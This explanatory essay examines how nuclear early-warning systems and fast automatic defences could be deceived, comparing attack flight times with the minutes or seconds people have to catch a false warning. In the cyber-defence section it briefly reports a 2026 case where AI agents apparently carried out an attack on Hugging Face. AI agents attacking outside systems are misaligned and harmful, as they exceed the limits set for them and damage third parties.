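# Can early-warning and automatic defence systems be fooled faster than people can correct them, and what would that do to nuclear deterrence?

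## What are early-warning systems, and what would it mean to fool one?

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and people a state uses to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. Satellites pick up the heat of the boosters shortly after launch, and ground radars track the warheads later, once they come within range. The system is the front end of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures behind a nuclear decision. The United States and Russia run large systems that date from the Cold War. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe China's as much simpler and free of old hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised.

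An intercontinental missile lands about half an hour after launch, so leaders can move to safety or decide on a response only if they get early warning. Similar sensors serve defences that shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft within seconds. In both cases, action starts with a machine's report that something is coming. An adversary who controlled that report could make a state respond to an attack that isn't happening or fail to respond to a real one.

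The public record contains no case of anyone deliberately deceiving a nuclear early-warning system into reporting an attack. Evidence about the danger is therefore indirect, and comes from accidents, conventional weapons, war games and experiments on software.

### The path of a warning

Most of the public detail is about the American system. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes what should happen after a missile is launched from a silo in Russia. Infrared satellites detect the booster's hot plume and send the data to warning teams at several command centres. The two most important are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces. The teams work out where the missile came from, what type of booster it has and how it is climbing. Within minutes, they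 must rate their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach to a conference call. The STRATCOM commander then describes the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one. At about this point, ground radars should detect the warheads, and the teams can confirm the attack.

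A 2011 STRATCOM instruction sets out the official terms for the analysts' part of this work. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction point by point, using a copy that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A newer text may have replaced it. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether that launch threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. In the units that send missile warnings to regional commands, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a warning message goes out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander can waive the second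 action.

If the president decides to retaliate, the order has to be sent back down to the weapon crews. Hays (2026) describes the steps in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the Pentagon's command centre turns his decision into a short encrypted message, and the crews check that message against sealed codes. At least two people must act to launch a weapon.

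Software already handles many of the steps between the sensor and the commander. When the data cross a preset threshold, for example by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, the system generates an alert by itself, according to Saltini and colleagues. Programs also merge feeds from different sensors, characterise the threat, lay out options and compose the order once a person has decided, but they do not make the launch decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls current systems semi-automated because machines detect and track while human operators interpret. She reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks.

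It is harder to say how much artificial intelligence NC3 itself contains. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. He also quotes the head of STRATCOM, who had told the Senate earlier that year that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. The two statements are probably compatible, because Shanahan's covers only direct integration. He thinks AI will almost certainly enter through neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis and surveillance, whose output nuclear commanders read without always knowing how it was produced.

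The United States also requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule called "dual phenomenology". The sensors must use different physical principles, and in practice they are infrared satellites and radars. Published accounts disagree on the stage at which the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent systems have detected the threat. In Wright and Fetter's sequence, the president is told of the threat on satellite data alone, and the rule applies later, to launching silo-based missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Hays similarly says that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Wright and Fetter's version is more specific and probably the better guide. If it is right, a false signal in one kind of sensor could trigger the emergency conference, but doctrine would not allow a launch on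 that signal alone.

Confirmation by two sensors offers some reassurance because it raises confidence that a warning is genuine, but a decision under a deadline may have to rest on that confidence without proof. An article in War on the Rocks describes a president who must decide whether to launch even if nobody has conclusively established that the warning is genuine.

### Malfunction, jamming, spoofing and masking

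An early-warning system can malfunction without any enemy action, because a part fails or nature produces something the designers did not foresee. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites reported American missiles that nobody had launched. Jamming is a crude form of attack in which an adversary overwhelms a sensor or radio link with noise. The operators lose information, but they usually know that they have lost it.

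Spoofing feeds a sensor or its software a false signal that the system accepts as real. Masking makes a real attack look harmless or keeps it from appearing at all. Wright and Fetter analyse how masking could work with a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a nuclear weapon into orbit and brings it down on its target before it has gone once around the Earth. If the attacker could pass the launch off as an ordinary satellite launch, the American sensors would correctly detect the booster, but people would mistake its purpose. Warning would come only when the weapon fired its engine to leave orbit, a few minutes before impact. Wright and Fetter think that such an attack would carry very high risk and that a state would consider it only in the direst circumstances, if it already believed a US nuclear strike was likely.

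Whatever the cause, the result is one of two errors. A false positive is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a real attack that the system does not report. The STRATCOM instruction calls the corresponding errors in regional missile warning a "false report" and a "mission failure". It also states that operators can adjust how often wrong reports occur but can never eliminate them.

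The adjustment differs with the mission. For missiles aimed at troops or bases in a region, which arrive quickly, commanders follow a policy of "assured" warning, which means they accept more false reports in order to get them fast. For an attack on the American homeland, the instruction allows little room for error. But both kinds of warning use the same satellites and ground stations, and Hayes points out that bad data or a cyber intrusion in these shared systems could affect both.

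Reducing the evidence a system needs before it reports an attack makes it easier to fake an attack but harder to hide a real one. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect.

### Why a wrong report matters for deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation of retaliation. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back; submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of the American force. But they estimate that as few as five warheads might be enough to target the president and senior commanders, who would order the retaliation, and the aircraft that would carry them to safety.

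That vulnerability is one reason states keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. The United States does not say publicly whether it would use the option, an ambiguity Hays describes as deliberate. The alternatives he lists are to wait for the first detonations or to ride out the whole attack before responding. Launch on warning makes a false positive much more dangerous, because decision-makers have to find the error before the time to launch runs out, without the conclusive evidence they would get by waiting to see whether anything explodes.

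Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little reason to strike first or to build up their forces. Crisis stability is the part of it that concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation. Shanahan's fear about AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers illustrates this temptation, because a state that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to fire early. Doubt about a state's own warning systems might also tempt its leaders to fire early, or it could make them more careful.

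### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort automated systems by the role a person plays. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action the machine proposes. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the machine has started.

In the first two arrangements, hesitation has different effects. A system with a person in the loop does nothing until that person approves, so a slow check only delays the action. With a person on the loop, the action goes ahead unless that person stops it, and a slow check may come too late. Delay can also be a failure in the first arrangement if there is a deadline. Under launch on warning, for example, a president who waits for certainty may lose the option to launch.

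American policy puts nuclear use in the first category. In the Senate testimony that Hays quotes, the head of STRATCOM promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a non-binding statement, that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. These promises address the risk that a machine launches without permission more than the risk that a person gives permission because the information on the screen is wrong. Shanahan worries mainly about the second risk, that AI across the wider system may create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. A human in the loop guarantees that somebody approves a launch, but how well this protects against a false warning depends on that person's chance of finding out that the report is mistaken.

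### The correction window

That chance depends on a comparison of two lengths of time. The correction window runs from a system's first wrong report to the last moment at which somebody can still stop the resulting action. A person can correct the error only if

time to notice + time to check + time to send a stop order < correction window.

People have more time to correct a false alarm if they respond by sending up bombers rather than launching missiles. Nobody can reverse a decision to launch once the missiles have gone, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and Hays notes that crews can recall a bomber but cannot disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

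In a hypothetical case, a country's warning software reports three incoming missiles at noon, but an adversary has inserted false tracks. The president believes the report and orders retaliation. The country's own missiles will leave their silos at 12:12, so the window for correcting the error is twelve minutes. At 12:05 an analyst notices that the three heat tracks are identical, which would be very unlikely for real missiles. She needs four minutes to get and compare the raw data, and the stop order takes one minute to reach the crews. It arrives at 12:10, two minutes before the launch.

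Now suppose the adversary varies the tracks slightly, so that the analyst does not become suspicious until 12:08. She checks and the order travels as quickly as before, but the order arrives at 12:13, a minute after the missiles have left. It is late because the deception took longer to notice, not because the weapons or the software became faster.

The test needs a small change for masking, because a hidden attack triggers no mistaken response for people to stop. Instead, the defenders must detect the attack before their time to respond runs out. In Wright and Fetter's disguised orbital attack, most of that time has passed before anyone has a reason to look.

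People who worry about fast, deceivable systems often claim both that an adversary can deceive the machines and that people will be too late to correct them. Shanahan makes both claims, arguing that errors from "adversarial manipulation" could spread through connected systems, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He bases his arguments on the nature of the technology and of crises, and offers no measurements for either claim.

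Either claim can be true without the other. If a system is easy to deceive but slow to act, its staff may be frightened but still catch the deception. An ordinary malfunction can still get through before anyone reacts if the system acts within seconds, even if it is very hard to deceive. The danger in the invented case required both a false signal good enough to pass and too little time to check it, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other.

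They are also not wholly independent, because a skilled deceiver chooses a signal that delays suspicion, which lengthens the first term of the sum. This limits what we can conclude from past false alarms, which came from faults that nobody had designed to survive a check.

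## How many minutes does a nuclear warning leave for checking?

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but there is less time than that to correct a false warning. A state that wants to fire on warning must launch its own missiles before the enemy's warheads land, and each step from satellite detection to launch takes time. The most detailed public timetable of the American steps is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Bruce Blair was a nuclear researcher at Princeton and a former launch officer for land-based missiles. Wright and Fetter take their timeline from his, so their agreement isn't independent support.

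### The American schedule

Blair starts the clock when a Russian missile leaves the ground and estimates when each American step would follow.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the booster |
| 4 | Analysts give their first confidence rating |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the warheads |
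| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and the Pentagon sends it |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Silo-based missiles leave |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

If the warning is false, people have 21 minutes to correct it, from the first detection at minute 1 until the first missile leaves at minute 22. Cancelling the launch would take up some of that time. Blair lists no step for this, but if a cancellation took as long to send and authenticate as the launch order, about four minutes, someone would have to start it by minute 18. That leaves about 17 minutes to find the error and prove it, almost all of them before the president decides.

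The best evidence, from radar, arrives late in this period. Until then, the only evidence of an attack comes from satellites. Wright and Fetter put radar detection at minute 10, while Blair puts it between minutes 10 and 15. A president who orders a launch at minute 17 would have had radar data for two to seven minutes.

American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The infrared satellites that followed raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes. The extra time comes at the start of the flight, before any radar can detect the warheads.

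### Why the window closes at launch

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight, for four to seven minutes in Blair's example. It then releases its warheads, which have no engines to turn them round and coast to their targets on paths set by their speed and direction at release. Hays noted that the crews cannot disable the missile in flight, so a stop order has no effect once the missile has launched.

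Submarines and bombers leave more time than silo-based missiles. In Blair's timetable, submarines begin to fire between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. If the alarm were false, people would know by minute 30, because nothing would have exploded. The silo-based missiles would already have been launched, but the submarines would still have their missiles on board and the bombers would be hours from their targets.

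The margin for submarines is less certain than the timetable suggests. Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the launch process takes 12 minutes for submarine missiles and two for silo-based ones. An order at minute 17 would therefore launch submarine missiles at minute 29, just before anyone could learn anything from the silence. The conclusion holds for bombers on any of these figures. The deadline is tight mainly because of the wish to fire missiles in fixed silos before an attack can destroy them.

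### Attacks that arrive sooner

The time people have to check a false warning depends on the attack they believe they are seeing, so a deceiver who wanted to rush the defenders would imitate a weapon with a short flight time.

A missile's flight time depends on its trajectory as well as the distance. Wright and Fetter calculate flight times to Washington from Vypolzovo, the closest Russian field of intercontinental missiles, 7,500 km away. On the most energy-efficient path, the warhead climbs to about 1,370 km and lands after 30 minutes. On a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and faster, it climbs to 300 km and lands after 21 minutes, but the missile can carry only 80 percent of its normal load. Wright and Fetter know of no public evidence that Russia or China has tested a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory.

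A weapon in fractional orbit, flying at 120 km, would cover the route in about 18.5 minutes. Satellites would detect its booster as early as any other, and if analysts recognised the type, they could notify the president just as quickly. Radars would detect the weapon later because it flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it for longer, cutting their detection range from 4,000 or 5,000 km to perhaps 1,000 km. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radar confirmation comes at minute 15, the weapon fires its engine to leave orbit at minute 17, the defenders can predict its target at minute 18, and it explodes at minute 20.

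In Blair's timetable, the last silo-based missile leaves ten minutes after the president's order. To launch the whole force before minute 20, the president would have to give the order by minute 10, just after the first briefing and five minutes before radar confirmation. If the president waited for that confirmation, the first missile would leave as the warheads arrived. If the weapon were aimed at Washington rather than the silos, the president could decide as late as minute 17, because the order would only have to leave the Pentagon in time, but nobody could identify the target until minute 18.

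Wright and Fetter nevertheless think the United States would have enough time to launch a response. They may be right if the president had chosen a response in advance, or if the crews worked as fast as Lewis's two-minute figure implies. But if each step takes as long as Blair says, commanders could not wait for radars to confirm the attack, as the rule requires, and still launch the full silo force in time.

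Submarines can also shorten the flight by moving closer to the target. Blair (2007) gives a range of 12 to 30 minutes for missile flights between the United States and Russia. In a 2005 US test, a submarine missile flying a lower path than usual reportedly covered 2,200 km in 11 to 12 minutes, about the lower end of that range. With a 12-minute flight, the president would have to order a launch by minute 7 for even the first silo-based missile to escape, and staff might still be trying to reach him then. In the 1960s, the US radar system for detecting launches from submarines off its coasts could give three to seven minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive. Wright and Fetter add that moving a submarine close to the American shore would expose it to anti-submarine forces.

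Some weapons might give no warning. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines near the US coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

Between India and Pakistan, distance alone makes the flight short. About 700 km separate Islamabad and New Delhi. For a projectile on its most efficient path over so short a range, a textbook approximation is

flight time ≈ √(2 × range ÷ g),

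where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The result is about 380 seconds, or a little over six minutes, and a real missile would need slightly longer because it takes time to reach full speed. A state that copied the American schedule would have its analysts' first rating by then, but its leader might not have joined the call. It could launch on warning only by cutting out most of the steps in which people check and consult.

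### A weapon disguised as a satellite

A ballistic missile is recognisable as a weapon at launch, but Wright and Fetter's weapon is disguised as a satellite, so the time left for checking depends on when people stop believing that it is one.

Analysts normally classify a satellite launch within minutes from its site, rocket and ascent, and from the notice warning aircraft to keep clear. Such launches are common, with 193 by the United States, 93 by China and 17 by Russia in 2025. An attacker could disguise a weapon as a satellite by using a familiar rocket and launch site and copying an ordinary satellite's orbit. The first sign of an attack would then be the engine burn that brings the weapon out of orbit.

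Wright and Fetter worked through this attack with real orbits and two targets, Washington and Omaha, where STRATCOM has its headquarters. In the Russian case, a single rocket from the Vostochny space centre carries weapons for both cities. Its orbit passes near Washington but well to one side of Omaha, so the weapons for Omaha need a powerful sideways push. The weapons hit Omaha about 8.5 minutes after the first burn and Washington after about 8.8 minutes. For a Chinese launch from Jiuquan, the times are 7.3 and 7.7 minutes.

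With two rockets, the attacker can choose an orbit that passes over each city, and the weapons can use their engines almost entirely for the descent. This cuts the warning to between 2.7 and 5.4 minutes. These times are upper limits, because analysts might at first mistake the engine burn for a routine change of orbit. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the first rocket has to be launched about 10 to 12 hours before the attack.

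The sideways push costs weight. Wright and Fetter give the total mass of each orbiting weapon as

weapon mass = warhead mass × F², with F = 1 ÷ [(1 + s)e^(−ΔV/2Vₑ) − s].

Here ΔV is the change in speed that the engine provides, Vₑ is the speed of its exhaust (2.75 km per second) and s is the mass of the engine's structure relative to its fuel (0.1). A weapon with a 200 kg warhead must weigh 370 kg in total to change its speed by 1.5 km per second, and 1,075 kg to change it by 4 km per second. A single rocket can therefore carry only a few weapons that reach far to the side, but in these examples it would carry enough to aim two warheads at each of five command targets.

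The table sets these attacks against Blair's timetable. For the disguised weapons, the clock starts with the first engine burn.

| Attack | Minutes to impact | Where the American schedule would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Vypolzovo to Washington, standard path | 30 | Silo-based missiles have left |
| Same route, depressed path | 21 | Crews are authenticating the order |
| Same route, fractional orbit | 18.5 | The Pentagon is sending the order |
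| Submarine missile, shortest flight in Blair's range | 12 | The president is deliberating |
| Disguised weapons, one rocket | 7–9 | Staff are connecting the conference |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 6–7 | Staff are trying to reach the leader |
| Disguised weapons, two rockets | 3–5 | Analysts are giving their first rating |

The defenders would have longer to discover the disguise. The single Russian rocket flies for 21 minutes before its first weapon begins to come down, the Chinese one flies for 65 minutes, and the attacks with two rockets leave hours. But the defenders would have no particular reason to look for a disguise, since everything they saw would match an ordinary satellite.

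Wright and Fetter still judge that fractional orbital weapons are not a game-changing advance. The technology is decades old, and a missile with a moderate engine for the descent can deliver less than a third of the warhead mass it could send on a normal path. The disguise could also fail, because states usually publish the air-traffic notice two or three days ahead and a sudden launch would look suspicious. An attacker could get round this by issuing a notice early in a crisis and repeatedly postponing the launch, as real launch operators often do.

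The warheads also might not survive re-entry. On the orbital paths that Wright and Fetter modelled, a warhead absorbs 1.6 to 2 times as much heat on its way down as on a standard path. A cautious attacker would want to test the warheads under those conditions first, and the United States would probably see the test. Finally, most American nuclear weapons would survive the attack, and the attacker could not rule out that a successor to the president was somewhere safe with authority to retaliate.

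These are good reasons for an attacker to hesitate, but they do not give the defenders more time. Wright and Fetter accept that four to nine minutes would probably be too short to move the president, and might be too short even to notify him. They also warn that states might respond to such weapons by shortening their own decision procedures in a crisis. Staff would then have less time to check whether an alarm was false, whatever had caused it.

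### Which states plan to fire on warning

The United States built its response schedule around the option to launch before incoming missiles hit, and it has kept that option. According to the National Security Archive, the Minuteman missiles in their silos stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended.

China appears to be building a similar option. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China probably made progress in 2024 towards what it calls "early warning counterstrike", a posture similar to launch on warning. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably corroborate the alert. These times are close to the American ones.

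China is also deploying the weapons for such a response. War on the Rocks counts 320 silos in three new fields, and the Department of Defense thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which is the skill a launch on warning requires. All this is a rival's assessment, often qualified with "probably" and "reportedly", and it covers the process only as far as the command centre. It doesn't estimate how long Chinese leaders would take to decide, so nobody can use it to work out how long China would have to correct a false warning. China also maintains its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which a counterstrike on a false warning would unintentionally break.

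The public evidence on Russia is older. In 2007 Blair described both the American and Russian systems as set up to launch on warning, with so much decided in advance that he called it "going to war by checklist". The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missile force if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders. Such a system could in principle reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leaders acting before they died. Moscow has not made enough information public to tell whether it has that effect in Russia today.

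### How much of the time is free for doubt?

A nuclear warning leaves minutes to respond, whereas some missile-defence interceptors must fire within seconds. But people can spend only some of those minutes checking whether the warning is real.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide range from two minutes to ten. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes for deliberation, and in The Japan Times (2017) he gave a maximum of ten for deciding whether to fire the silo-based missiles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, assumed three to seven minutes in 1979. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best for weighing the options. The estimates probably differ partly because they count from different starting points. If the radars in Blair's timetable detect the warheads only at minute 15, a president who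 waits for radar confirmation has two minutes left, which is close to NTI's estimate.

Much of even this time goes to questions other than whether the warning is real. The STRATCOM commander's one-minute briefing covers the threat, the possible responses and the civilian deaths each would cause in Russia. The early-warning teams then update their predictions of where the warheads will land. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in exercises and real events, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. A defence secretary with a good reason to distrust the satellites might never get the chance to explain it. Blair feared that the procedure itself could push a president into "retaliation" for an attack that had not happened.

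Analysts have more time to check a warning than the president does. They have three minutes with the satellite data before they give their first rating, and they can keep checking while staff set up the conference and the president deliberates. That gives them about 16 minutes before the order, provided they keep checking after reporting "high" confidence and someone interrupts the conference if they change their minds.

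Faster software could save only a limited amount of time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, think that automation, properly used, could give decision-makers more time, but that it could also make warning systems harder to understand and tempt people to trust them over their own judgment. In Blair's timetable, the analysis before the first rating takes three minutes, so a program that did it instantly could save at most that much. People now use those minutes to examine the evidence. Most of the remaining time goes on reaching people, briefing them and letting them think.

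Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out a study, which Congress had called for in 2018, of the benefits and risks of giving the president longer to decide. Some people concerned about the shortage of time feared a launch on a false warning. Others feared that the pressure to respond to a real attack would lead the president to miscalculate. The president has the same few minutes in either case, and at minute 10 he may not know whether the attack is real.

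## Which defences act before a person can check?

If a defence has only seconds to act, the people in charge make most of their decisions beforehand, by choosing what the machine may do by itself. The table lists four kinds of system, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Defence | Time for a check | What the machine can do alone | Cost of a mistaken action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber counterattack | Perhaps under a second | Block traffic and strike back | Damage to an innocent party's computers |
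| Ship guns, Aegis and Patriot | Seconds to about a minute | Choose a target and fire | An aircraft and its crew |
| Boost-phase interceptors (planned) | None to about 45 seconds | Possibly choose a target and fire | Another country's satellite launch, perhaps a crisis |
| Perimeter | No fixed deadline | Pass launch authority to an officer | Nuclear war |

### Cyber defences that strike back

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency. He described MonsterMind, an agency programme that he said was still in development. Its software would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack at the border and then strike back at its source with no person involved. There is no public evidence that the agency ever switched on the automatic counterattack.

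Software that blocks harmless traffic by mistake cuts some people off until an engineer restores their connection, but software that strikes back at the wrong computer may shut down something that people depend on in another country. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, so the defending software may identify only the last computer in the chain. In his example, somebody in China makes an attack look Russian, and the American software hits a Russian hospital.

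Software could do that damage less than a second after it detected the traffic. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can take days. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. OpenAI could search its own systems for the answer, but a government that suspected a hostile state would not have that access. One case can't establish how long attribution usually takes, but it would have to be many thousands of times faster than this for a person to identify the attacker before an automatic reply.

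According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, a military task force that protects American missile-defence networks plans to have "passive anomaly detection" in place by the end of 2026. Such software normally flags unusual activity for someone to act on.

### Guns and missiles at close range

Phalanx, an American ship gun, is designed to stop missiles that have got past all other defences. It has its own radar, and the US Navy says it can find, evaluate, track and shoot at a target by itself.

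Crews let a ship's gun fire automatically because a missile can cross the gun's range too quickly for anyone to check that the target is real. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, is hidden from the ship's radar by the curve of the Earth until it is about 25 km away. It would then hit the ship in about 83 seconds. The gun is effective over roughly the last 1.5 km, which the missile crosses in five seconds. A missile three times as fast would leave about 28 seconds in all, and less than two within the gun's range. The crew therefore make the important decision earlier, when they switch the gun to automatic.

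A machine in that mode can be wrong without doing much harm. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of radar-reflecting foil to draw away an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was reportedly in automatic mode, and it locked on to the foil and fired before anyone could intervene. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

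Aegis and Patriot have a much longer range. Aegis links the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots at aircraft and missiles. Crews of both can choose a setting that requires a person to approve each shot. At the most automatic setting, the system fires at any target that fits criteria the crew set in advance, such as speed, height and direction, unless somebody stops it.

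The automatic settings exist mainly for targets that leave no time for a person to approve firing. The medium-range missiles recently fired at Israel travelled at about 3 km per second, according to a study by the American Physical Society (APS, 2025). At that speed, a missile covers its last 30 km in ten seconds. A mistake can do more harm than with a ship's gun, because an interceptor missile can destroy an aircraft many kilometres away. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

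Holding fire can also get people killed. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the January 2024 drone attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. The attacking drone arrived while a friendly one was returning, and the defenders fired no interceptor. Three soldiers died and more than 40 were wounded.

Drones now put the same pressure on the defenders of ordinary bases, because they come in large numbers and leave seconds to respond. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, discussed defences against them. Hiatt wants people to start in the loop and eventually move outside it as they come to trust the system. His company sells such defences, so he isn't neutral, but the shortage of time is real regardless of his interest.

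### Interceptors for missiles that are still climbing

Defenders against intercontinental missiles have more time if they wait until the warhead is coasting through space. A warhead from North Korea coasts for 20 to 30 minutes, which may allow more than one attempt to hit it, according to the American Physical Society (APS). But the attacker can surround the warhead with decoys, because a light balloon follows the same path in space as a heavy warhead.

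The Trump administration's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, included interceptors in orbit. To avoid decoys, these would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it has released anything. That would leave the defenders almost no time to discover any other kind of deception.

Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, provides the figures for working out how much time remains. He assumes a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. Satellites can't reliably detect it for the first 30 seconds, and computers need about 15 more to estimate where an interceptor could meet it. The earliest possible shot is therefore 45 seconds after launch. The interceptor must hit by second 175, because after that the missile is nearly fast enough to reach its target anyway. This gives a deadline:

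latest firing time = 175 seconds − interceptor's flight time.

If an interceptor accelerates steadily at a rate a until it has gained a speed v, and then coasts, the time it needs to cover a distance d is

flight time = d/v + v/(2a).

The first term is the time the trip would take at full speed, and the second is the extra time needed to reach that speed. Wright uses an acceleration 15 times that of gravity, or 0.147 km per second squared. With 2,000 interceptors spread evenly along their orbits, the nearest one may have to travel 510 km.

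| Speed gained by the interceptor | Flight time | Latest firing time | Time to decide | Satellite mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km per second | 130 seconds | Second 45 | None | 855 kg |
| 6.6 km per second | 100 seconds | Second 75 | 30 seconds | 2,490 kg |

Allowing people 30 seconds to decide nearly triples the mass of every satellite, because the interceptor must then fly faster, which takes much more fuel. Adding more fuel beyond that gains little time, because an interceptor that accelerated the whole way would still take 83 seconds to cover 510 km. At this acceleration, no design could give people more than 47 seconds to decide.

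In Blair's account, analysts first rate a warning four minutes after launch, a minute after the interceptor would have hit or missed its target. The president could not approve the shot in time, and anyone who did could not rely on the normal warning process.

The missile's burn time makes a large difference, and the attacker chooses the missile. Against a liquid-fuel missile that burns for five minutes, Wright finds that allowing 30 seconds to decide raises the satellite's mass by only about a third, from 780 to 1,030 kg, even with the interceptors more widely spaced. But against North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, the lighter interceptor in the table would have to launch 35 seconds into the burn, before the computers could aim it. Wright also cites Pentagon studies that found designers could build missiles that burn out in less than a minute.

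### What the missing seconds are for

"Decision time" is the APS study's term for the time between the first estimate of a missile's path and the shot to intercept it. The defenders would use this time to find out whether they had detected an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a spoof. Without it, the study concludes, they would have to fire "almost automatically".

Even 30 more seconds of observation would help the defenders considerably. The missile travels less than 10 km between detection and second 45, which reveals little about its type or destination. Wright calculates that by second 75 it has covered about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, so the defenders can tell whether it uses solid or liquid fuel.

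Better software might shorten the calculation, and APS acknowledges that machine learning could bring gains that nobody has yet measured. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that proposed a swarm of small interceptors called Brilliant Swarms, appeared to argue that AI tracking would let them fire very early. Wright doubts that this would help. However good the software is, the first moments of a missile's flight reveal little about its course, and an interceptor fired on a poor estimate needs extra fuel to correct its path.

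Cost also pushes designers towards automatic fire. APS estimates that, even with almost no decision time, a defence would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit against one Hwasong-18 and about 16,000 against ten fired together. Scoles reports in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* that the Congressional Budget Office estimated about 7,800 for ten missiles. Whichever estimate is closer, giving people time to think would mean paying for heavier interceptors or more of them.

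### What a mistaken shot would cost

The first loss from a mistaken shot is the interceptor, and few interceptors would be within reach of any one missile launch. Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost phase missile defense* reports that an earlier APS study, from 2003, found the defence would have time to fire only once. An attacker could exploit this without hacking anything. Wright suggests that a salvo might include cheap rockets without warheads, which the defenders could not tell from real missiles before they had to fire.

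The target might also be a peaceful space launch. Frederick Lamb, who co-chaired the 2003 study, warned in remarks carried by SpaceWar that the defenders might have to decide before they knew whether they were looking at a space mission or an attack. China alone made almost two space launches a week in 2025, and an automatic defence would have to identify every launch correctly.

A mistaken firing would be made worse by its location, because interceptors would have to meet many North Korean missiles over China, hundreds of kilometres inside its borders. APS expects the defence to fire at least several interceptors, and perhaps dozens, and expects those that miss to come down in China or Russia. It concludes that the consequences of a mistaken firing "could be very serious".

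A correct shot could endanger bystanders too, since stopping the booster may leave the warhead intact and let it fall short of its target. The Arms Control Association, citing the 2003 study, reports that defenders would have to hit a North Korean missile aimed at the American interior within a specific ten-second window to keep its warhead from landing on Russia. Pausing to check might therefore spare a harmless rocket, but it might also let a live warhead fall on a third country.

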